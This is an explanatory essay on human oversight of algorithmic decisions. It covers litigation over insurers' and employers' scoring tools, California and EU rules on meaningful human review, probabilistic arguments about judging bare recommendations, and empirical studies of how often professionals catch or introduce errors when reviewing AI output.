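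In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the court can check whether they did without deciding what Medicare should have covered.

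The most informative ruling since then is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), a 9 March order on evidence from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether it was designed to replace physicians' decisions, how the company evaluated and paid its coordinators, and what its internal AI Review Board did. It may withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool, because the judge was not persuaded that these are relevant to the claim that UnitedHealth broke a promise about who decides. The families could therefore win without anyone learning whether the tool's predictions were accurate.

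On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence. Georgetown Law lists only the amended answer and a scheduling order after that, up to 18 September. Under a timetable from May, the case would be ready for trial in December 2027. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict in effect made the decisions.

### Why secrecy mattered more in Houston than in Wisconsin

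In all four disputes, the institution said that the output was a guide or one factor and that a person decided. The courts tested this claim differently. Smith looked at the school district's policies and targets, and the Amsterdam court looked at what Uber's reviewers had contributed. The Wisconsin court relied heavily on the sentencing judge's own account of his reasoning. Policies and targets are better evidence than a decision-maker's own account, because almost anyone who signs a decision will believe that they made it. The Minnesota order on staff incentives should produce evidence similar to policies and targets.

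The two American judgments are partly compatible. Smith described *Loomis* as a case about a factor that did not determine the outcome, whereas Houston's teachers could lose their jobs because of their scores. Loomis could also check his answers against what he knew of his own record, but a Houston teacher's score depended on the results of thousands of pupils she had never taught, and she was not allowed to see those results.

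The courts disagreed about how much a person must be able to check. In Loomis, the Wisconsin court found it enough that the defendant could verify the inputs and argue against the result, while the Houston court required that teachers be able to test the calculation. The Houston standard would probably have required disclosing the formula in Loomis or leaving out the score. That standard is more convincing when the score weighs heavily in the decision, because a person who can see only the inputs cannot discover a mistake in the calculation.

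### California's rules on human involvement

California's privacy regulator has defined what a human must do for a decision to count as more than the machine's. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties specific to it. These decisions include ones about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. The regulations apply if a business uses the technology to replace human decision-making entirely or substantially, which means without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

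- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A caseworker who sees only "0.82" and does not know what it measures would fail the first test. If she also never opened the file, she would fail the second. The business would then have to tell people about the technology beforehand, explain on request how it was used on them, and let them opt out unless an exception applies, such as the one for businesses that offer an appeal to a qualified human.

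A business whose reviewers pass all three tests is exempt from these requirements. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially helps a human decide, but the regulator dropped that part in 2025. As a result, an applicant may learn less about a score if a competent person considered it than if nobody did. The business also initially decides whether its own reviewers qualify, and it has an interest in finding that they do.

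The regulations cover only businesses, so even in California they would not have helped a public school teacher or a criminal defendant. Drivers like those in Amsterdam would have a much better case, because the regulations also cover independent contractors who lose their work.

### Physicians and insurance refusals

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI tool refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another competent health professional may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The tool also may not base its determination solely on a group dataset, and relying on a length of stay predicted from other patients would reasonably count as doing so.

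The duty to consider these things matters more than the professional's title. The insurer Cigna faces a lawsuit over a system that, according to the complaint described by HEALTH CARE un-covered, let its doctors refuse claims in batches at about one a second. A physician signed those refusals too. The California law specifies what the physician must consider, but it sets no minimum time and does not require the insurer to show the physician what the tool relied on.

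The California law probably would not have protected Walter or Lokken even if they had lived there, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, just as it overrode most of the claims in Minnesota. Since January 2024, federal rules have required these plans to judge medical necessity from the patient's own circumstances. In guidance that February, the Medicare agency said that a plan may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay but may not end coverage on the prediction alone. That is close to what happened to Walter, although a plan can still argue that it had other grounds for ending coverage.

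### The Platform Work Directive

The EU responded to cases like Uber's with Directive (EU) 2024/2831, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated reply.

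The Directive's right to an explanation covers decisions that an automated system took or merely supported, so human involvement does not make the right less certain, as it does under the GDPR. In the Amsterdam case, the drivers first had to prove that Uber's human reviews were close to meaningless. Under the Directive, they could have asked for an explanation without proving this.

The Directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to monitor the effects of automated decisions, to give them the training and authority to override those decisions, and not to dismiss or discipline them for doing so. A target like the one reported at naviHealth, backed by the threat of dismissal, would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

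The directive does not specify what the person who closes an account must see or how long she must spend on it, so a platform could still formally comply with a reviewer who approves whatever the software flags. The requirement for written reasons makes such approval riskier, because she would have to sign a statement that the driver can check against his own trips. Drivers also depend on their national legislature, because a directive binds member states and a worker generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. In a country that missed the deadline, a driver still has to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing national law.

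## Why is a recommendation alone not enough to judge it by?

Most of the rules described so far require a person to review an AI system's recommendation but leave open what else she sees. Baum and colleagues argue that if she sees only the recommendation, she often cannot be responsible for what she decides. A separate argument from basic probability theory leads to a similar conclusion and helps show when a recommendation alone is enough.

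### Herbert's disagreement with the system

Baum and colleagues start from a widely discussed condition on moral responsibility, that a person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing. The same action can be described in several ways. Suppose someone flips a switch, turns on the light and, through a freak coincidence, electrocutes her neighbour. She could know that she was flipping a switch but not that she was electrocuting anyone, so she is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution.

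Herbert, the personnel manager, is in a similar position if he rejects April because his hiring system ranked her low. He knows he is rejecting her. If the system marked her down for being a Black woman, he is also discriminating against her, but he has good reason to trust an accredited system and no way to discover the bias. He is therefore responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, which is what she would want to blame him for. An explanation of the ranking could change this, even if the system never used her race directly. If Herbert saw that it had relied on her college, hobbies and postcode, he might recognise the college as historically Black and check how the system had ranked similar candidates.

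Herbert's position gets worse when he has an opinion of his own. Suppose he reads the ten best applications before he looks at the recommendation, and puts April in his top three because she has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. These are good reasons, but not conclusive ones. The system leaves her out of its top three. Herbert can't tell from the recommendation alone whether the system has a bug or a bias, or whether it has found that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which would turn his reasons for hiring her into a reason against.

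The argument then runs as follows:

1. If Herbert and the system agree, he does what he would have done anyway, so the recommendation was pointless.
2. If his own reasons are conclusive, he should act on them whatever the system recommends, so it was pointless again.
3. If they disagree and his reasons are not conclusive, he cannot tell whether the system is mistaken or better informed.
4. Whichever way he then decides, his choice is arbitrary. He does not know whether he would wrong April by following the system or harm his company by ignoring it, so he is not directly responsible for doing either.

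The recommendation can therefore improve Herbert's decision only when he has no good way to use it. The system's reasons would help, because he could compare them with his own. They might disagree about facts. If the system had recorded too little work experience for April, for instance, he could settle that by checking her CV. Or they might agree on the facts but weigh them differently. Baum and colleagues imagine that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, so neither Herbert nor the system counts the degree in her favour. The system also treats the bribe as a sign of poor integrity, whereas Herbert, who has few scruples, thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. Once he knows why they disagree, he can make up his mind, for better or worse. If he learned only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he could not tell whether the bribe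 had led it to disregard her degree, counted against her in itself, or both.

The first step of the argument overlooks that agreement can reasonably make Herbert more confident, and he might skip a second interview as a result. But how much more confident he should be depends on whether the system used different evidence to reach its view, and he cannot learn that from a bare recommendation either. "Arbitrary" in the fourth step is also too strong if Herbert knows how often the system is right when they disagree. Baum and colleagues concede this in a footnote, and the main objection to their view is based on a good track record.

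### The missed payment

The same difficulty arises in lending. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if the probability of default is above 70%. Applicants for this loan are as likely to default as to repay, so the odds of default are 1 to 1 before anyone looks at an applicant's record. The model gives one applicant an 80% probability of default, or odds of 4 to 1, so what it found in her record multiplied the odds by four.

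That record shows a missed payment, but the loan officer knows that the applicant paid on time and her bank failed to process the transfer. How far the officer should lower the 80% depends on how much the missed payment contributed to that figure.

| Effect of the missed payment on the odds | Odds without it | Probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied them by 4 (the score rested on it alone) | 1 to 1 | 50% | Lend |
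| Multiplied them by 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% | Lend |
| Multiplied them by 1.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | Refuse |
| None (the model never used it) | 4 to 1 | 80% | Refuse |

The decision changes if the payment multiplied the odds of default by more than about 1.7. The officer knows the score, the cut-off and the decisive fact about the applicant, but she still cannot tell whether to lend. Reading the file more carefully will not help, because it only confirms that the bank made a mistake. If she thinks the first and last rows are equally likely, her best estimate of the chance of default is halfway between them, at 65%, and she lends. But if the model ignored the payment, that loan has an 80% chance of default.

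The table assumes that the officer can separate the payment's effect from everything else and that a clean record is no evidence either way. In a complex model, both assumptions may be false. A simpler remedy may be for her to correct the record and run the model again. The new score would reflect the correction whether or not she understood the old one.

But a second run helps only with facts that the model takes as inputs. Suppose the officer knows instead that the applicant's brother has promised in writing to cover any payment she misses, but the form has no box for guarantors, so there is nothing to correct. If the officer can see a list of the model's inputs, she at least learns that the score doesn't reflect the brother's promise, so she can lower it without counting the promise twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes this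 overlap between what the person knows and what the advice already reflects central to a general model of AI advice. Whether advice helps depends partly on how much information it adds to what the person already has, which she cannot tell from the advice alone.

### Agreeing without learning anything

Comparing the officer's probability with the model's sometimes does nothing to resolve this, even when both are well calibrated.

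Suppose a firm will default if its earnings and debts are in different currencies, and will repay otherwise. Each could be in euros or dollars, and all four combinations are equally likely. The model has data only on the firm's earnings, which are in euros. Since the debts could be in either currency, its estimate of the probability of default is 50%. The officer knows only that the debts are in dollars, so her estimate is also 50%. She learns nothing from the model's estimate, because it would also have been 50% if the firm earned dollars. If she could see the fact behind that estimate, that the firm earns euros, she would know for certain that it will default.

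The officer and the model each hold one bit of information, and neither bit helps predict the answer without the other. Both are right to estimate 50%, but because their estimates match, the officer may take the model's as confirmation of her own.

Two theorems describe what people can learn from each other's probabilities. *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), by the economist Robert Aumann, considers two people who start from the same prior probabilities and then receive different information. It proves that if each knows the other's current probability for some event, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), by John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis, shows how two such people can reach agreement. If there are finitely many things each might have learned, and they take turns stating their probabilities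 and updating on what they hear, their probabilities become equal after a finite number of rounds. But the probability they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by pooling their evidence. The officer and the model agree at 50% from the start, while the pooled evidence puts the probability at 100%.

The currency example depends on an exact balance. Suppose instead that 60% of firms owe dollars, whatever they earn. The model's figure is then 60% for a firm that earns euros and 40% for one that earns dollars. An officer who understands the set-up can work out the currency of the earnings from the figure, compare it with the debts and get the right answer. A probability alone can therefore be enough to identify the evidence behind it, if the officer knows which evidence would have produced which number.

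Working backwards from a score to the evidence is easy when there is one input with two possible values. Rotterdam's welfare model had 315 inputs, so very different files could produce the same score, and a caseworker could not tell from the score what was in the file. A scoring model also doesn't usually exchange estimates with the caseworker. It produces one score and does not revise it in response to her estimate. The theorems also assume that both sides start from the same prior probabilities, and a caseworker who has only a score cannot confirm that.

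### How people combine their own knowledge with a prediction

This matters because overseers often know things that the system doesn't. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied patients who came to an emergency room with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The standard risk score for such patients uses nine inputs, while the doctors could also examine the patients. For most values of the score, the doctors' decisions about whom to admit helped predict which patients with the same score would suffer an adverse event.

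Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, found something similar at Georgia State University, where five advisers held 5,269 meetings with students in a programme that used algorithmic warnings. They estimate that two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked. The advisers' notes mention money problems, career goals and personal circumstances. The statistical test behind the estimate can rule out the use of such context but cannot prove it, so the true share may be lower.

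People are less good at combining such knowledge with a prediction. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. The researchers expected participants to use "naive advice weighting", which means averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's and always giving the algorithm the same weight, whether or not they have information it lacks. Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas and a shopkeeper predicts 140 because of a festival next week. Her prediction may be right if the algorithm has no data on the festival, but she should stay near 100 if the algorithm has already accounted for it. If she always gives the two predictions equal weight, she will order 120 in both cases.

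The participants did tend towards this habit, and it raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed people the algorithm's input features, without having to reveal how it worked, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which cut error by 34%. Predicting sales is very different from judging a person's benefit claim, but the second result is directly relevant to the missed payment because it shows that people use their own knowledge better when they can tell what information the algorithm uses.

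Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran a larger test in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI system's probabilities for various abnormalities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. In one version, each radiologist assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier reading. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

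The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history made the radiologists more accurate on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though their estimates moved towards those predictions. Seeing the predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the predictions were very confident and reduced it when they were uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading but made those who were confident less accurate.

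To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. Leaving out some notation, their model is

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own information).

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both the AI's evidence and her own (*b* = *d* = 1), and counts only what the AI adds to the evidence she already has. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own (*b* < *d*), and they treated the two as independent although both came partly from the same X-ray.

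Suppose a radiologist makes the second mistake, counting shared evidence twice. She starts at even odds, sees a shadow on the lung and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1. The AI also arrives at 4 to 1, from the same shadow alone. She treats the two judgments as separate evidence and multiplies the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. The right answer is still 4 to 1, or 80%, because there is only one shadow. Agarwal and colleagues show that this mistake can leave someone worse off than if they had never seen the AI's predictions, whereas someone who only gives the AI too little weight still gains from seeing them.

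This result suggests that a little context will not solve the problem. The radiologists still counted evidence twice, even though they knew that the AI used only the X-ray, had read about its development and accuracy, had looked at 50 example cases and had answered comprehension questions. A list of inputs works well when the overseer's own knowledge is clearly on the list or clearly off it, as with the brother's guarantee. It helps much less when she and the system look at the same image, because she then needs to know which parts of the image the prediction relied on. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations of that kind help in practice.

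*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports another problem with using AI to read chest X-rays. Without AI predictions, radiologists gained most from the clinical history in the cases where it was most informative. With AI predictions, this pattern reversed. Some drop in the history's value is rational, since a good reading of the image leaves less for the history to add, but the actual drop was about 2.6 times what this would justify. The radiologists stayed active but engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's prediction. This happened in all but the most skilled groups.

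This is consistent with the finding that radiologists give the AI too little weight, because a person can underrate a system on average and still rely on it too much in the cases where she has something to add. Naive advice weighting produces this pattern. Telling such radiologists to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would improve some of their decisions and worsen others.

### Is a good track record enough?

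The philosopher Alex John London thinks the demand for explanations is often misplaced. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he draws on the comparison with aspirin and lithium described earlier. Medical knowledge of causes is patchy, and treatments with a convincing rationale have often turned out useless or harmful. London therefore thinks it matters more to test a system's accuracy carefully and for doctors to use it only for the tasks on which it did well. On this view, Herbert does not need the system's reasons if he knows how accurate it is.

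Suppose that on a yes-or-no question about each applicant, Herbert is right 80% of the time and the system 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Only the system will be right for 18% of applicants, and only Herbert for 8%, so they will disagree on 26%. When they disagree, the system is right more than two times in three, which gives Herbert a good reason to follow it instead of choosing arbitrarily.

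But if he follows this policy, his decisions are the same as the system's, so 90% of them are right and the company would do just as well without him. If he had enough information to settle every disagreement correctly, he would be wrong only about the 2% of applicants whom both of them misjudge, and 98% of the decisions would be right. No real overseer would gain all eight percentage points, and the possible gain is smaller if people and systems tend to make the same mistakes. Still, this gain is the main reason to have Herbert check individual decisions, and he cannot get it by relying on the track record.

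The record also describes an average. If 80 in every 100 applicants with a score of 80% default, the model is perfectly calibrated at that score. But the default rate could still be only 50% among the few whose files wrongly list a missed payment. London's argument is strongest when the overseer knows nothing that distinguishes the case from those in the tests.

A track record can also be hard to obtain. Baum and colleagues point out that it is difficult to establish whether someone has picked the best applicant from a pool. Nobody learns how a rejected applicant such as April would have done, just as nobody learns whether a refused borrower would have repaid the loan.

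Overseers come to rely more on a system once it has been in use for a while. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an FDA-approved tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool deserved more trust, or they may have begun checking less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but it is a rough measure because many other things affect whether a patient survives. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others accepted nearly all of them, so they cannot all have been responding correctly to the tool's track record.

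### When a bare conclusion is enough

An overseer can do without the basis of a conclusion if at least one of these conditions holds:

- She can check the conclusion itself at a reasonable cost.
- No plausible error in the conclusion would change her decision.
- The system has a good record on cases like this one, and she knows nothing relevant that it might have missed or counted wrongly.

Mathematics offers the clearest examples of the first condition. Someone who is told that 8,051 is 83 times 97 can check by multiplying, without knowing how anyone found the factors. Mathematicians can also write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, in which a small program checks every step. If the program accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if an AI system found the proof by luck. The mathematician still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem she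 cares about, because the program would also accept a correct proof of a different statement.

If a system reports that page four of a form lacks a signature, the caseworker can turn to page four and check. A report that nothing is missing is harder to check because she would have to read the whole form. Predictions are harder still. A loan officer cannot check today whether an applicant will default next year. Some questions, such as whether a particular candidate is the best one, may never be settled.

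As for the second condition, suppose the model had put the applicant's probability of default at 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1. Even if the wrongly recorded missed payment had multiplied the odds by four, the corrected probability would be 83%, and the bank would still refuse the loan. To conclude this, the officer must know that one missed payment never multiplies the odds by much more than four. She needs some general knowledge of the model, but not an explanation of this particular score.

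The third condition also requires more than it seems to. An officer who knows only what is on the application form, and knows that the model used all of it, can be fairly sure that she has nothing to add. If she has also met the applicant, she needs at least a list of the model's inputs to tell whether she knows something it didn't use. And if she has nothing to add, it is unclear why she should review the case. In fact-checking experiments by Agarwal and Moehring (2025), the best way to divide cases between people and an AI system was to automate those in which the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Showing them the prediction added a negligible benefit over giving them those cases without it.

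*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) provides important evidence that bare recommendations can do better than this. In its online experiment, each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several recommendation algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow advice only when they were unsure, so it aimed to influence those cases rather than simply recommend the decision most likely to be right. Participants who used it made better decisions than either people without help or the best algorithm alone.

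A designer who knows where people go wrong can therefore improve their decisions without explaining the basis of the advice. This may take less work than explanation, but it depends on the designer correctly predicting when people will follow the advice. An overseer like Herbert still could not tell which recommendation was the bad one.

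## How often do overseers catch AI errors?

An overseer can catch many of an AI system's errors and still leave more errors than she found. Suppose a system answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 200 (2%) wrong. The overseer corrects 40% of these errors, leaving 120, but she also overrides 3% of the 9,800 right answers, adding 294 new errors. After her review there are 414 errors, about twice as many as before. Even if she had corrected all 200 original errors, her wrong overrides would have left 294, more than the system made.

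### When review adds more errors than it removes

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that she overrides. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*.

In other words, her correct overrides must outnumber her wrong ones. In the example, only 80 of her 374 overrides are correct. She is 13 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, but she would have to be more than 49 times as likely, because the system gives 49 right answers for every wrong one.

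The same overseer would be useful with a worse system:

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 294 | 414 |
| 7% | 700 | 280 | 279 | 699 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,440 |

She does as much good as harm when the system's error rate is about 7%. If the provider lowers the rate further, she does more harm than good unless she also overrides fewer right answers. She would probably override less as she came to trust the system, but she might then catch fewer errors too.

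Counting errors is enough only if they all matter equally. Let *L* be the harm from leaving a wrong answer in place and *F* the harm from overriding a right one. Review is then worthwhile if

*ecL* > (1 − *e*)*wF*.

With a 2% error rate, review therefore does more good than harm only if leaving a wrong answer in place is more than 3.7 times as harmful as overriding a right one. Suppose the 10,000 answers are X-rays that a tool marked as normal. The overseer finds 80 missed fractures and sends 294 healthy patients for another scan, which most hospitals would accept. Now suppose they are benefit claims that a system cleared of fraud. The overseer finds 80 frauds but wrongly accuses 294 honest claimants, and many people would rather have no review than accept that.

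### Experts who received bad advice

Few studies report both *c* and *w*, but both can be calculated from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, and they made the first ten suggestions correct so that it would seem credible. Of the other 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

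| Radiologists' experience | Wrong suggestions they corrected | Right suggestions they overrode | Expected errors in 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 15.3 |
| Moderate | 24.8% | 18.7% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 11.5 |

The last column applies these rates to the 12 wrong and 28 right suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have made 12 errors. Only the very experienced radiologists made fewer, and only slightly. The inexperienced ones corrected wrong suggestions at about the same rate as they rejected right ones.

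The simulated product was wrong in 30% of these 40 cases, a high error rate. If it were wrong less than 28% of the time, even the very experienced radiologists would do worse than the product, assuming they still caught its errors and overrode its correct answers at the same rates. Radiologists might override a better product less often, so these figures are not a forecast for a hospital.

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received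 error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians with error-free advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with faulty advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the physicians with faulty advice got about 62% of the other three right. Some of them may never have looked at the advice, so this figure is not quite the rate at which they caught errors. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether faulty advice was worse than none.

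The physicians who received error-free advice still got 9.5% of the diagnoses wrong. If we treat 62% as *c* and 9.5% as *w*, such physicians would make fewer errors than a model that errs in one case in five, but more than a model that errs in one case in twenty. Six cases per doctor are too few for precise estimates, but the calculation shows that a catch rate alone isn't enough to tell whether oversight reduces errors.

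### Does oversight prevent discrimination?

An overseer may also have to correct a system that predicts well but treats people unfairly. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, that tested whether professionals do this.

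The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well from details such as age, education and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, while the "fair" models did not.

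Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some chose on their own, some with a fair AI and some with a generic one. Those with an AI saw its grade for each characteristic as well as its overall grade, so they had more than its conclusion. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose did well.

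The professionals followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often. Without AI, their choices favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared, but the bias against Italians remained. The generic AI strongly favoured men, and the professionals who used it discriminated against women. Both the generic AI and these professionals also favoured Germans.

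Yet the professionals did not follow either AI closely. When an AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But even this weak influence turned a bias against men into one against women, so an organisation cannot assume that staff who often disagree with a system are filtering out its bias.

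The payments may have discouraged the professionals from resisting the generic AI, since gender and nationality helped it predict who would do well. Thirteen participants who gave follow-up interviews described a similar pressure at work. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even if these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. According to the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), overseers often go along with an AI system's bias when it fits their organisation's norms.

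Recruiters in Denmark did better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared almost 59,000 searches for candidates at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal. The recruiters' own lists were fairer to both genders than an AI recommender's lists. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's candidates first and then searched for more themselves. But the recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on how hard a job seemed to fill, so the searches may have differed in other ways. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photos and gender from its recruiters, whereas the Joint Research Centre displayed gender on every screen, which might explain much of the contrast.

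### Better than the person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. This gap was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as most overseers do.

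The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, working with the AI improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same researchers, who used a similar set-up and an equally accurate AI in each:

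| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For every 100 birds, they corrected 17 more answers than they spoiled. These net figures don't show how often people overrode the AI. In the hotel task, they might have corrected 5 answers and spoiled 9, which would mean they mostly deferred to it, or corrected 20 and spoiled 24, which would mean they overrode it far too freely. The two problems would need different remedies.

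Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. This is a problem for oversight, since organisations often buy a system because it outperforms their staff. AI has also improved a great deal since these experiments, so it probably now outperforms people at many more tasks.

Results varied widely around the average across the experiments, which used doctors, students and online workers. In most experiments, people made the final decision on every case after receiving the AI's input. Only three assigned separate parts of the task to people and the AI in advance. Those three showed an average gain, but it could have been due to chance.

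### Staff who resisted wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study real errors instead of planted ones. The county gives staff on its child-welfare hotline a risk score for each family, to help them decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff saw wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been. They found that staff were less likely to follow a score if it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

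The staff knew what the caller had alleged, which the tool did not use, and they could look up the family's records. This may have helped them notice scores that did not fit, but they still followed some wrong ones. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool would have shown with the correct inputs. The study does not show whether staff could recognise a correctly calculated score that was a bad prediction about the child.

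### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence of success comes from a trial in Sweden that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. With AI, a commercial system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the radiologists used it:

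- One radiologist read each mammogram with a score from 1 to 9. Two read those with a score of 10, which made up about 7% of the total.
- The radiologists could see the score from the start.
- For scores of 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas and scored each one. The radiologists had instructions to read the image before turning these marks on.
- The system flagged roughly the riskiest 1%. The radiologists were supposed to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

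Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, according to *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). With or without AI, they correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Hernström and colleagues also report that radiologists needed 44% fewer readings with AI.

Screening with AI detected 338 cancers, compared with 262 without AI, but the difference in missed cancers was much smaller. Doctors later diagnosed about 82 cancers that screening with AI had missed (1.55 per 1,000 women), compared with about 93 without AI (1.76 per 1,000), a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers found with AI might otherwise have appeared only after the two-year follow-up, and others might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, most of them were small invasive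 cancers, and screening with AI did not find more of the least aggressive early cancers.

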